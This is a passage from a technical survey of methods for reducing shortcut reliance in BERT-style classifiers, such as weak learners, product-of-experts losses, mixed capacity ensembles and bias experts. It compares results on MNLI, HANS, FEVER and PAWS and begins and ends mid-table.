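| TinyBERT's wrong answer | Share of errors | Errors that also contain a known cue |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 43% (negation word in the hypothesis) |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% (at least five words in common) |
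| Neutral | 3% | not counted |

In one of these examples, the premise says that Jon "stood in silence" and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything." The correct label is entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction. In another, the premise describes a concession by conservatives and the hypothesis attributes it to Democrats. Nearly all the words match, and TinyBERT predicted entailment, but the correct label is neutral.

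Two cues from the earlier literature thus account for 86% of the errors. The evidence is slightly weaker for overlap than for negation, because two sentences on the same subject can easily share five words. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction. A bias model built from a list of negation words would have missed this pattern.

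### What each example contributes

The effect on the main model depends on whether the weak learner is confident and whether it is right. Sanh and colleagues work this out for two labels, where one number per model is enough. Let *w* be the weak learner's logit and *m* the main model's, with positive numbers favoring the correct label. The combined probability of the correct label is

σ(*m* + *w*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*m* + *w*))

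and the example pushes *m* upward with a strength of 1 − σ(*m* + *w*). The table gives this strength for a main model that is undecided and for one that already gives the correct label a probability of 0.88.

| Weak learner | *w* | Push when *m* = 0 | Push when *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 4 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Certain and wrong | −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

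As with any bias model, an example has almost no influence on training when the weak learner confidently predicts the correct label, and it counts as in ordinary training when the weak learner is uncertain. When the weak learner confidently predicts a wrong label, the example's gradient stays large long after the main model has learned to predict the correct one. The gradient falls to 0.1 only when the main model's own probability for the correct label reaches 0.998.

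MNLI contains examples of all three kinds. The method depends on the confident errors, which include counterexamples to a cue but can also include mislabeled examples. Sanh and colleagues placed their groups on a "data map", which plots how the probability of each example's label changes during training. The confident errors fell in a region where earlier work had found many labeling mistakes. Product of experts gives more influence to both these mistakes and real counterexamples.

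### Results of limiting size

Sanh and colleagues averaged their results over six runs. The HANS average in the table is the mean of the two columns before it. "Hard" is the part of MNLI's matched test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS entailed | HANS non-entailed | HANS average | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
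| Product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| Mixed loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

Accuracy rose by 30 points on non-entailed examples but fell by 17 on entailed ones, so the HANS average rose by only about 6. Clark and colleagues gained about as much, from 62.4% to 67.9%, with a bias model designed around overlap. Dropping the description of the cue therefore made little difference to the gain on HANS, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI by 3.2 points.

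The gain also varied by rule. On the lexical overlap rule, the debiased model gained about 22 points on non-entailed examples but lost about 28 on entailed ones. The net improvement came from the subsequence and constituent rules, as it did with the known-bias version.

The mixed loss barely changed results on MNLI's hard sets, which contain the examples that hypothesis-only classifiers get wrong. Scores rose 0.7 points on the matched set and fell 0.3 on the mismatched one, even though negation, a cue in the hypothesis, caused many of TinyBERT's confident errors. A model can become less reliant on overlap without improving on these hard examples.

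The mixed loss is the product-of-experts loss plus 0.3 times ordinary cross-entropy. The second term lets the main model learn from examples the weak learner already gets right. The mixed loss recovered 2 of the 3.2 points lost on MNLI and lowered the HANS average by less than 1 point.

The same method had different effects on fact verification and question answering. The SQuAD columns show F1, and the FEVER columns show accuracy. The first adversarial test adds the sentence that most hurt the performance of a group of BiDAF models, so the sentence was not chosen to fool BERT.

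| Training | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | SQuAD | Adversarial, chosen sentence | Adversarial, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 55.1 | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Product of experts | 82.0 | 60.0 | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| Mixed loss | 85.3 | 57.9 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| TinyBERT alone | 69.4 | 43.1 | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |

On SQuAD, pure product of experts lost 5.6 points and gained almost nothing on the adversarial tests, while the mixed loss did better on all three test sets. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT learned useful information about the task along with the cues, and that removing everything it had learned was therefore a mistake.

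Knowing the cue helped on FEVER-Symmetric. Debiasing with the claim-only model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained almost 10 points, about twice as much as debiasing with TinyBERT. TinyBERT reads both the claim and the evidence, so its predictions reflect some fact checking as well as the cue.

Sanh and colleagues also added a number standing for a label to each of 20,000 MNLI training examples and trained both models on these alone. As the share of correct numbers rose from 60%, the main model's test accuracy fell more slowly with product of experts than with ordinary training. Near 100%, both methods did badly, as in the similar test by He and colleagues. At 90%, TinyBERT's test accuracy was 0%. Sanh and colleagues describe the numbers in the test data as random, but random numbers would be right a third of the time, so 0% suggests that they were always wrong.

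### Why the weak learner has to stay weak

A larger weak learner can capture subtler cues, but it also learns more of the task, and product of experts discourages the main model from learning either. Sanh and colleagues tried weak learners with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As size increased, the main model's accuracy rose on non-entailed HANS examples and fell on MNLI, slowly at first. With the largest weak learner, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS examples, 3% on entailed ones and 28% on MNLI. Its HANS average was 50%, no better than guessing, and its MNLI score was below the 33% expected from guessing.

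The formula for the combined prediction explains how a main model can get so bad. Suppose the weak learner is right with *w* = 6 and the main model is wrong with *m* = −3. The combined probability of the correct label is σ(3), or 0.95, so the loss is only 0.05, even though the main model alone would give that label a probability of 0.05. Training therefore does little to correct the main model. A strong weak learner is confident and right on most of the training data, so the main model learns mostly from the few examples the weak learner gets wrong. Disagreeing with the weak learner lowers the loss on those examples, and disagreeing on the rest adds very little. At test time, the main model predicts without the weak learner, so nothing offsets its errors.

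Any developer would notice an MNLI score of 28%, but choosing among the smaller sizes is harder, because MNLI accuracy falls gradually and the main model's gains can be measured only on a challenge set. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, found that the best size for the bias model depends on the cue. They trained each bias model only on examples containing one known cue and then measured the main model's accuracy on counterexamples. For MNLI hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise, the smallest BERT worked best, raising accuracy from 28.6% to 45.3%, compared with 37.8% for BERT-base. For cues in FEVER's claims, BERT-base worked best, with 89.8% against 86.9% for the smallest BERT and 82.5% for ordinary training.

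Many of these differences are within a few standard deviations over three runs. Still, a bias model of the same size didn't ruin the main model here, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 82.7%. The choice of training examples can therefore limit a bias model as well as its size can. However, Zhao and colleagues needed to know the cue to choose those examples, and they used counterexamples to pick the size.

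### A bias model with 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues limited the weak learner's training data without knowing the cue. They fine-tuned a copy of BERT-base on a random 2,000 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, or about 0.5%. For FEVER and the paraphrase dataset QQP, 500 examples were enough. The weak learner then made predictions on the training examples it had not seen, so it could not have memorized their labels.

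The planted-code experiment suggested a simpler method, which is to stop training the main model early and use the result as the bias model. Such a model isn't confident, however. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 expected from random guessing. Training for three passes on 2,000 examples gave much more confident predictions.

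The weak learner must be confident for the product-of-experts loss to treat the examples it gets right very differently from those it gets wrong, because the loss uses its probabilities. Suppose the main model gives three labels equal probability. If the weak learner gives its top label 0.4 and each of the others 0.3, the gradient on the correct label's logit has size 0.6 when the weak learner is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.025, the sizes are 0.05 and 0.975.

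Utama and colleagues used this to choose the settings without a challenge set. They tried training on 500 to 2,000 examples for one to five passes, and looked for a weak learner that was right on 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Checking both conditions requires only the ordinary labels.

A model that is nearly always sure but wrong a third of the time is badly overconfident, though, and Xiong and colleagues showed how this affects the main model. Suppose the weak learner gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 on a group of examples, of which 65% are contradictions and the rest are split evenly between the other two labels. By their formula, a main model with no further information does best by scoring contradiction at 0.65/0.95 = 0.68 and each of the other labels at 0.175/0.025 = 7. It would learn to avoid answering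 contradiction, even though that is the correct label for most of these examples. The overconfidence that makes examples easy to separate also encourages over-correction, which real evidence in the sentences has to outweigh.

Ten weak learners trained on different random samples had fairly stable accuracy, between 61% and 65% on MNLI's development set. To check what they relied on, Utama and colleagues split that set into examples that a simple overlap model gets right and examples it gets wrong. The weak learners scored 79% to 85% on the examples the overlap model got right and 56% to 59% on the rest. When the set was split the same way using a hypothesis-only model, they scored 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. One weak learner never got beyond guessing, but this is easy to notice and can be fixed by drawing another sample.

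### Annealing

A weak learner that captures several cues at once removes more examples from training than a bias model built for one. Utama and colleagues counter this with annealing, which gradually flattens the weak learner's predictions. At training step *t* out of *T*, they raise each of its probabilities to the power α and renormalize:

*b*_j becomes *b*_j^α / Σ_k *b*_k^α, with α = 1 − *t*(1 − *a*)/*T*

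The power starts at 1 and falls linearly to a chosen minimum *a*. The table shows the effect on *b* = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), again with a main model that gives each class equal probability.

| α | Flattened prediction | Push if the weak learner is right | Push if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | (0.83, 0.08, 0.08) | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) | 0.32 | 0.84 |
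| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Training is ordinary when α = 0. The mixed loss of Sanh and colleagues has a similar effect, but its share of ordinary training stays fixed instead of growing.

Annealing can bring the shortcut back. On paraphrase detection, Utama and colleagues tested progressively lower values of *a*, from 1 to 0, using reweighting instead of product of experts. Scores on the PAWS challenge set stayed reasonably high down to 0.6 but fell to the level of ordinary training at 0. A model can evidently still learn a shortcut late in training, so they used *a* = 0.8 in their main experiments.

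### Results of limiting data

The weak learner of Utama and colleagues works with several debiasing objectives, including reweighting and confidence regularization. The table below gives averages over five runs with product of experts. The MNLI, HANS and FEVER rows show accuracy, and the QQP and PAWS rows show F1 separately for duplicate (paraphrase) and non-duplicate pairs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Known cue | Weak learner | Weak learner, annealed |
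|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| HANS | 61.5 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 63.1 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| QQP, duplicates | 87.9 | 84.3 | 77.4 | 80.7 |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.9 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 48.7 | 50.3 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 17.6 | 61.2 | 69.4 | 59.8 |

Using the weak learner worked as well on HANS as using a bias model designed for overlap, but it lowered the MNLI score by 2.2 points more. Annealing recovered 1.2 of those points but lowered the HANS score by 1.7.

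The FEVER comparison is less favorable to the weak learner than it looks. The known-cue score comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose method gained almost 10 points over a baseline of only 56.5%. Debiasing with the weak learner gained 2 to 3 points over a higher baseline. The two groups may not have used the same test, because the challenge set has two versions. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary BERT scored 58.3% on one and 65.3% on the other.

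The biggest changes are on PAWS, where F1 on non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.4. But F1 on duplicates fell by 4.6 points on PAWS and by 10.5 on QQP itself. Much of this is because the debiased model answers "duplicate" less often. About 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "duplicate" would score about 47 on duplicates and 0 on non-duplicates, while one that never did would score 0 and about 82. Ordinary BERT is close to always answering "duplicate". The debiased model can distinguish the pairs to some extent, since it still scores 44 on duplicates, but the 52-point gain overstates how much better it understands word order.

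### Size and data compared

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) compare both approaches in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*. Each cell gives accuracy on the ordinary data, then on the challenge set. The first weak learner uses the mixed loss and the second uses annealing.

| Method | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 63.1 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
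| 4 million parameters | 83.3 / 67.9 | 84.8 / 65.7 | 88.0 / 46.4 |
| Small random sample | 81.9 / 66.8 | 85.9 / 65.8 | 86.1 / 56.3 |
| Bias experts | 82.7 / 72.6 | 85.6 / 68.1 | 86.8 / 58.1 |

The two weak learners perform about equally except on PAWS, where limiting the data helped more. Even the best PAWS score is below the roughly 69% a model could get by calling every pair a non-duplicate.

Jeon and colleagues improve on TinyBERT with bias experts. They argue that a classifier with three labels makes a poor bias model because softmax forces the probabilities to sum to one, so lowering one label's probability raises the others. They therefore train one small yes-or-no classifier per label, such as "contradiction or not". They use an ordinary TinyBERT to weight the training examples, so that each expert concentrates on examples of its own label that are easy for TinyBERT and examples of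 the other labels that are hard for it. This makes the contradiction expert learn the cues to contradiction rather than to entailment.

With the experts, accuracy on non-entailed HANS examples rose from 41.4% to 51.8%, while accuracy on entailed ones fell only from 94.5% to 93.5%. This is a better trade-off than earlier methods achieved. Training the experts for less time slightly raises the main model's accuracy on MNLI but lowers it on HANS. With experts trained for 2,000 steps, the main model scored 83.8% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS, compared with 83.3% and 71.0% when they were trained for 10,000 steps.

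Better pre-training still helps more on HANS than any of these methods. Ravuru and Srivastava got 74.5% from RoBERTa-base with ordinary training, similar to Tu and colleagues' result. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) measured 76.2% for Qwen3-235B without fine-tuning it or including examples in the prompt.

### Easy examples without a shortcut

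The assumption behind weak learners can fail in a way that challenge sets don't reveal. The main model may reach the right answer by different means than the bias model, an objection Modarressi and colleagues raised to product of experts in general. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) had already measured how often this might happen. For both TinyBERT and an ordinary BERT-base, they deleted each word of an example in turn and recorded how much the correct label's logit changed. If the two models depend on the same words, the two lists of changes should be similar. Human judges who looked at samples of the lists largely agreed with the similarity measure.

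TinyBERT and BERT-base were both right on 62% of MNLI's validation examples, but on about a third of those they relied on clearly different words. On FEVER, the proportion was close to half, which may help explain why TinyBERT did worse there than a claim-only bias model. In one MNLI example, the bias model depended mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT-base also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked". Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the influence of examples where the models rely on different words wastes training data. They add that using different words doesn't make a model unbiased, since the model may be following another cue.

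One argument for weak learners is that they capture several cues at once, which should help on data with other cues or none. Utama and colleagues tested this by training on MNLI and evaluating on other NLI datasets. They used confidence regularization, which softens the training targets instead of multiplying predictions. The last two columns show the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training.

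| Test set | Ordinary training | Known overlap cue | Weak learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |

The weak learner never reduced performance, and its average gain was 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the known cue. But most of the 1.1-point gain comes from SICK.

Sanh and colleagues found larger effects in both directions after training on SNLI. Product of experts raised accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail and from 58.3% to 62.8% on SPR. It lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.3% on the GLUE diagnostic set and from 81.2% to 78.1% on the hard part of SNLI. The mixed loss instead raised accuracy on hard SNLI to 0.8 points above the original 81.2%. However, Sanh and colleagues chose its weighting separately for each dataset using labeled development data from that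 dataset, which isn't possible without knowing how the test data will differ from the training data.

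## Training the biased model and the main model together

In 2020 Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer tried to make their earlier methods work without a description of the cue. They trained a smaller model on the whole task, froze it and used it as the bias model. According to *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, this "always leads to poor performance", sometimes close to chance. The researchers think the small models had learned valid strategies as well as cues, so the main model avoided both.

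Yet the frozen weak learners of Sanh and colleagues and Utama and colleagues worked, probably because they were weaker. Clark and colleagues chose small models that do well on their own, so that the models could capture many kinds of cue. On questions about images, their small model was only about six points less accurate than the main one (67% against 73%), whereas TinyBERT is almost 18 points behind BERT-base on MNLI. When Sanh and colleagues tried a weak learner about ten times the size of TinyBERT, their main model fell to 28% on MNLI, which looks like the same failure. Neither group tested the other's small model, so this explanation is an inference.

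A frozen biased model has to be weak enough before the main model starts training. Clark and colleagues avoid this requirement by training both models at once, in a method they call Mixed Capacity Ensembles.

### The joint loss

Let *p* be the main model's scores for the labels, *b* the small model's scores and π the class prior, the frequency of each label in the training data. The method computes three predictions:

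- combined: softmax(log *p* + log *b* + log π)
- small model alone: softmax(log *b* + log π)
- main model alone, for use at test time: softmax(log *p* + log π)

Keeping the prior separate avoids the double counting that the 2019 version of product of experts left uncorrected. The loss for each example is

loss = cross-entropy of the combined prediction + *w* · cross-entropy of the small model alone

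with *w* = 0.2.

The second term determines which model learns the cue. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and the only thing to learn is a cue that is right 90% of the time. The combined prediction can be equally good whichever model learns the cue. The same kind of tie allowed learned-mixin to ignore its bias model. The table shows how the second term changes the total.

| Where the cue is | Combined loss | Small model's loss | Total with *w* = 0.2 |
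|---|---|---|---|
| In the small model only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.390 |
| In the main model only | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.464 |
| Half its effect in each | 0.325 | 0.398 | 0.405 |
| Its full effect in both | 0.452 | 0.325 | 0.517 |

Training should favor the first row, but the loss is only 0.015 higher in the third row, where each model gives the cued label a probability of 0.75 and the product gives it 0.9. Training therefore does little to make a main model that has learned half the cue unlearn it.

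### Making the two models learn different things

To strengthen that reason, Clark and colleagues want the two models' features to be conditionally independent given the label, so that among examples with the same label, one model's features carry no information about the other's. The features can't be independent across all examples, because both models' features predict the label.

If *x*_h and *x*_l are the features of the main (high-capacity) and small (low-capacity) models, conditional independence implies

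P(*y* | *x*_h, *x*_l) ∝ [P(*y* | *x*_h) / P(*y*)] · [P(*y* | *x*_l) / P(*y*)] · P(*y*)

This is the derivation behind product of experts, but Clark and colleagues use it in reverse. They force the ensemble to multiply two separately fitted predictions, rather than assuming independence and concluding that multiplication is right. The result is accurate only if the features are conditionally independent, so training pushes them toward conditional independence.

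They enforce this with bi-level optimization, where solving one optimization problem requires solving another inside it. For every batch of examples, the inner problem fits a small linear classifier on top of each model. Each classifier learns to predict the label as well as it can from its own model's features, without taking the other model into account. For the main model, the fitted parameters are

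θ_h* = argmin_θ Σ_i L(softmax(log *c*(*g*_h(*x*_i), θ) + log π), *y*_i) + α Ω(θ)

Here *g*_h(*x*_i) is the main model's feature vector for example *i*, *c* is the classifier, L is cross-entropy and Ω(θ) is the L2 norm of the classifier's weights. The penalty, with α = 0.002, keeps small changes in the features from causing large changes in the solution. The small model gets its own classifier in the same way. The outer problem then adjusts both models' features to reduce the joint loss, and its gradient includes how the fitted classifiers would change in response.

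In the example above, this rules out the third row of the table. If the cue is fully present in both sets of features, each classifier gives the cued label a probability of 0.9, because that is the best it can do alone. The product is then 0.988, which is overconfident, and the total loss is 0.517. Removing the cue from the main model's features now lowers the total loss by 0.127 instead of 0.015.

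The procedure needs batches of at least 256 examples, with every label well represented, because each classifier is fitted only on the batch. Fitting also requires the correct labels, which aren't available at test time, so the final model uses parameters fitted on a large sample of the training data.

### Results on MNLI and HANS

The main model was BERT-base, and the small model was a version of Decomposable Attention, an older model that ignores word order. Each row shows the average of ten runs. The "Hard" and "MNLI" results both come from the mismatched development set.

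| Training | MNLI hard | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 61.0% | 84.3% |
| Mixed Capacity Ensembles | 77.6% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| Without separately fitted classifiers | 77.2% | 64.3% | 83.4% |
| Fitted classifiers, treated as constants in the gradient | 76.4% | 62.2% | 83.9% |
| Adversarial penalty instead | 77.1% | 63.0% | 83.4% |
| Known hypothesis-only bias model | 79.8% | 62.2% | 76.9% |

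On these tests, nearly all of the improvement came from the plain joint loss. The separately fitted classifiers added 0.3 points on the hard examples and 0.2 on HANS, and fitting them without passing gradients through the solution was worse than leaving them out. They helped far more on visual question answering, where the full method raised accuracy from 57.7% to 68.4%, compared with 59.1% for the plain loss. However, they slightly hurt performance at recognizing animals in photos.

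The last row is an approximate upper bound, because its bias model captures exactly the cues that the hard examples test. Mixed Capacity Ensembles achieved almost half of that row's gain on the hard examples, and lost one point on ordinary MNLI, compared with more than seven for the method in the last row. For HANS, the better comparison is the 2019 product of experts with a known overlap cue, which gained 5.5 points over its own baseline, while Mixed Capacity Ensembles gained 3.4.

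Frozen TinyBERT with the mixed loss also gained 5.5 points on HANS, but it didn't improve on the mismatched hard examples. Joint training helped more against cues in the hypothesis and less against overlap, possibly because Clark and colleagues tuned *w* on examples from challenge sets, including MNLI's hard examples but not HANS. They used the same value for all tasks to limit how much this helped.

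The biased model must have less capacity than the main model. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both, results were often worse than with no debiasing, and the biased model often did as well as the main model or better on ordinary data. A smaller biased model adds about 30% to BERT's training time and nothing at test time.

### A bias classifier inside BERT

Ghaddar and colleagues removed the second network. Their bias model is a classifier attached to the third of BERT-base's twelve layers. They chose a low layer because earlier research had found that BERT's lower layers mainly encode words and syntax. Clark and colleagues had tried layers 3 and 6 as their small model and found no benefit, possibly because even those layers are powerful. The newer design limits how much the classifier learns.

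For a pair of sentences, let *h*_i be the layer-3 vector for token *i*. Let *b*_y and *p*_y be the probabilities that the bias classifier and the full model give to the correct label. Training then works as follows:

1. The classifier assigns an attention weight *a*_i to each token, with the weights summing to one, and predicts the label from the weighted average Σ *a*_i *h*_i.
2. Random noise disturbs the tokens it relies on. Each *h*_i becomes *h*_i + *a*_i *z*_i, where *z*_i is a random vector with mean zero, before it enters the next layer.
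3. The main model's loss is −*w*_m log *p*_y. The weight *w*_m is 1 − *b*_y if *b*_y is above 0.8, and 1 otherwise.
4. The bias classifier's loss is −*w*_b log *b*_y. The weight *w*_b is *p*_y if *p*_y is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

If the bias classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to an example's correct label, that example has a weight of 0.05 in the main model's training, while an example at 0.79 has full weight. Examples that the main model still predicts poorly also get little weight in the bias classifier's training. The classifier should therefore train mainly on easy examples at first, with harder ones added later.

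The table gives means over six runs, with accuracy on the ordinary data first and on the challenge set second.

| Training | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 55.1 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 / 71.2 | 86.9 / 63.8 | 90.2 / 46.5 |
| Without noise | 83.7 / 68.6 | 85.5 / 61.6 | 90.4 / 42.4 |
| Without weights on the main model's loss | 84.0 / 62.8 | 85.1 / 57.4 | 91.0 / 36.7 |
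| Without weights on the classifier's loss | 81.5 / 64.6 | 83.9 / 60.3 | 89.3 / 39.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the main model's weights, and noise adds two to four points. The last row again shows what happens when the bias model is too strong. Without weights on its own loss, the bias classifier's training accuracy on FEVER rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of examples it got confidently right rose from 16% to 28%. The main model then learned less from those examples, and its accuracy fell even on ordinary data.

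In one MNLI pair, one sentence says that a man's knees were bothering him, and the other says he was in "tip-top condition". Recognizing the contradiction takes some understanding, so a pure bias model should fail on this pair. Weighting the bias model's loss prevented it from learning the correct label, which it gave a probability of 0.77 without the weights and 0 with them.

The 8.7-point gain on FEVER-Symmetric is larger than the gain with frozen TinyBERT from the same baseline, and close to the gain with a known claim-only bias model. The standard deviation of the HANS score is only 0.2 points, which is surprisingly small because HANS scores usually vary much more between runs.

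The method adds about half a million parameters, needs one round of training and, according to Ghaddar and colleagues, takes no longer than ordinary training. But they chose the layer and both thresholds on the challenge sets, as Clark and colleagues did with *w*. The same values worked for all three tasks, and layers 3 and 4 worked about equally well, so the results may not depend much on the exact choice. Tuning on the challenge sets still used information that a strictly bias-agnostic method wouldn't have.

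Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, deliberately erase features instead of using noise. They train an auxiliary network to predict the label from an intermediate layer, then freeze that network and change the layers below until they no longer supply the features it uses. Training alternates between these two steps.

### One expert for each label

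Jeon and colleagues return to training the bias model and the main model in separate stages. Their bias model is made up of "bias experts", one yes-or-no classifier per label. The idea came from an experiment on MNLI and FEVER. Compared with ordinary classifiers, yes-or-no classifiers became confident sooner on examples that follow a known cue and more slowly on counterexamples, and both tendencies are useful in a bias model.

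Each expert is a TinyBERT that reads both sentences. If *s* is its probability for its own label and *q* is the probability that an ordinary TinyBERT gives to the correct label, its loss on an example is

- −*q*^α log *s* if the example has the expert's label
- −(1 − *q*)^α log(1 − *s*) if it has another label

The loss averages the two groups separately and weights them to correct for "not contradiction" being about twice as common as "contradiction". On MNLI, α is 0.2, so an easy example of the expert's own label (*q* = 0.9) has a weight of 0.98 and a hard one (*q* = 0.1) has a weight of 0.63. These weights are reversed for the other labels. A softmax over the three experts' outputs gives the bias prediction *b*, and the main model trains on the product-of-experts loss plus 0.3 times ordinary cross-entropy.

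Jeon and colleagues removed each part in turn to see how much it contributed.

| Bias model | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Bias experts | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Without the *q* weights | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Three-label classifiers instead of yes-or-no | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| Neither | 67.9% | 65.7% |

The yes-or-no question seems to matter more than the weights, but differences of this size are hard to interpret. On FEVER, α is 0.01, so even an example with *q* = 0.1 keeps a weight of 0.98. Removing weights so close to 1 shouldn't lower the score by 1.2 points, so much of that difference may be due to chance. Routine choices matter about as much. The HANS score was 69.4% without the correction for unequal groups and 69.6% with another way of merging the experts.

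Most of the improvement over a single TinyBERT on HANS comes from the lexical overlap rule, where accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 66.0% to 83.7%. The gains were 8 points on the subsequence rule and 5 on the constituent rule. QQP has only two labels, so the yes-or-no question is the same as the original task. Jeon and colleagues attribute the improvement on PAWS to the weights alone.

The table compares the three designs, each with its own baseline. The FEVER-Symmetric baselines differ too much to compare the scores directly.

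| Design | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS | Extra cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Capacity Ensembles | 61.0 → 64.4 | not tested | not tested | About 30% more time |
| Classifier on layer 3 | 62.4 → 71.2 | 55.1 → 63.8 | 33.5 → 46.5 | 0.5 million parameters |
| Bias experts | 62.4 → 72.6 | 63.1 → 68.1 | 33.5 → 58.1 | 16 million parameters for three labels, plus separate training |

The experts need more parameters as the number of labels grows. A topic classifier with 20 labels would need 21 TinyBERTs, or about 84 million parameters, approaching the size of BERT-base.

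### Where the cues are supposed to be

Mixed Capacity Ensembles can remove only cues that the small network can represent. For text, this network ignores word order, so it can represent the rule that shared words mean entailment, but not the subsequence rule, which requires the words to be adjacent. Clark and colleagues expect complex cues to matter less because models are less likely to learn them. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) supports this with experiments on ordinary and medical images, in which spurious features did harm only when they were easier for the model to learn than the features relevant to the task. But a cue can be easier for BERT to learn than the task and still be too complex for a network that ignores word order.

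The small model can also learn simple patterns that are valid. For example, the words "how many" are a good reason to expect a number, whatever the picture shows. For visual questions, Clark and colleagues therefore let the small model rule out very unlikely answers at test time, which raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%. They didn't do this for MNLI.

Research on image models gives some support to the assumption that cues are readable in early layers. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos where the background usually matched the bird. After one pass through the data, classifiers on the early layers misclassified nearly all the birds on mismatched backgrounds, often confidently. But only 10% to 20% of the misclassified examples came from the group with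 the worst accuracy, so the method uses the classifier's confidence as well as its errors.

The same study trained a small language model to imitate a larger one on MNLI, giving more weight to examples with confident early errors. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 77.9% for a method that found errors with a separate model. However, the larger model had learned from full cue labels, so this is weak evidence for debiasing without them.

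In text, a cue may enter the network in an early layer and affect the answer in a late one. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews in which certain actors' names predicted the verdict. Inserting a name associated with bad reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. They swapped internal activations between inputs and traced the effect mainly to the first layer, which processes the name, and to attention heads in the last two layers, which turn it into a label. A classifier on layer 3 could probably still detect this cue, because it learns its own link between name and label. It could miss a cue such as writing style, which may take more layers to compute.

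Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that shortcuts have no single location in image networks. They trained some blocks of layers on data with a planted or exaggerated cue and the others on clean data. No block alone accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly added the cue, later layers mostly lost the useful features, and the pattern varied with the dataset and the architecture. If language models behave similarly, adding noise at layer 3 addresses only part of the problem, and the best layer for BERT on MNLI may be wrong for another model.

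Bias experts depend on cues that point towards one label, but an expert can also learn by elimination. Overlap suggests entailment and negation suggests contradiction, so the expert for "neutral" could become confident about any pair with neither, even if nothing in the pair suggests neutrality. Jeon and colleagues designed the *q* weights to discourage this by making easy examples of other labels count for less. The same weights would also make an expert learn less from a real cue that only rules its label out, like the number in the earlier Excluder experiment, although the effect would be mild with α = 0.2.

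## Reweighting examples and softening their targets

Product of experts changes the main model's prediction during training. Simpler methods leave the prediction unchanged and either give easy examples less weight or replace their labels with less certain targets. Ghaddar and colleagues took the first approach with the classifier they attached to BERT's third layer.

Let *p*_b be the bias model's probability for an example's correct label and *p*_m the main model's. The two losses that change an example's weight are

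- example reweighting: −(1 − *p*_b) log *p*_m
- debiased focal loss: −(1 − *p*_b)^γ log *p*_m

Confidence regularization gives every example full weight. It takes a teacher model's probabilities, flattens them on examples that are easy for the bias model, and trains the main model to match the result. The table shows what the three methods do to four examples. The last column is for a teacher that gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the other two.

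| Bias model's probability for the correct label | Weight, example reweighting | Weight, focal loss with γ = 2 | Target for the correct label, confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.37 |
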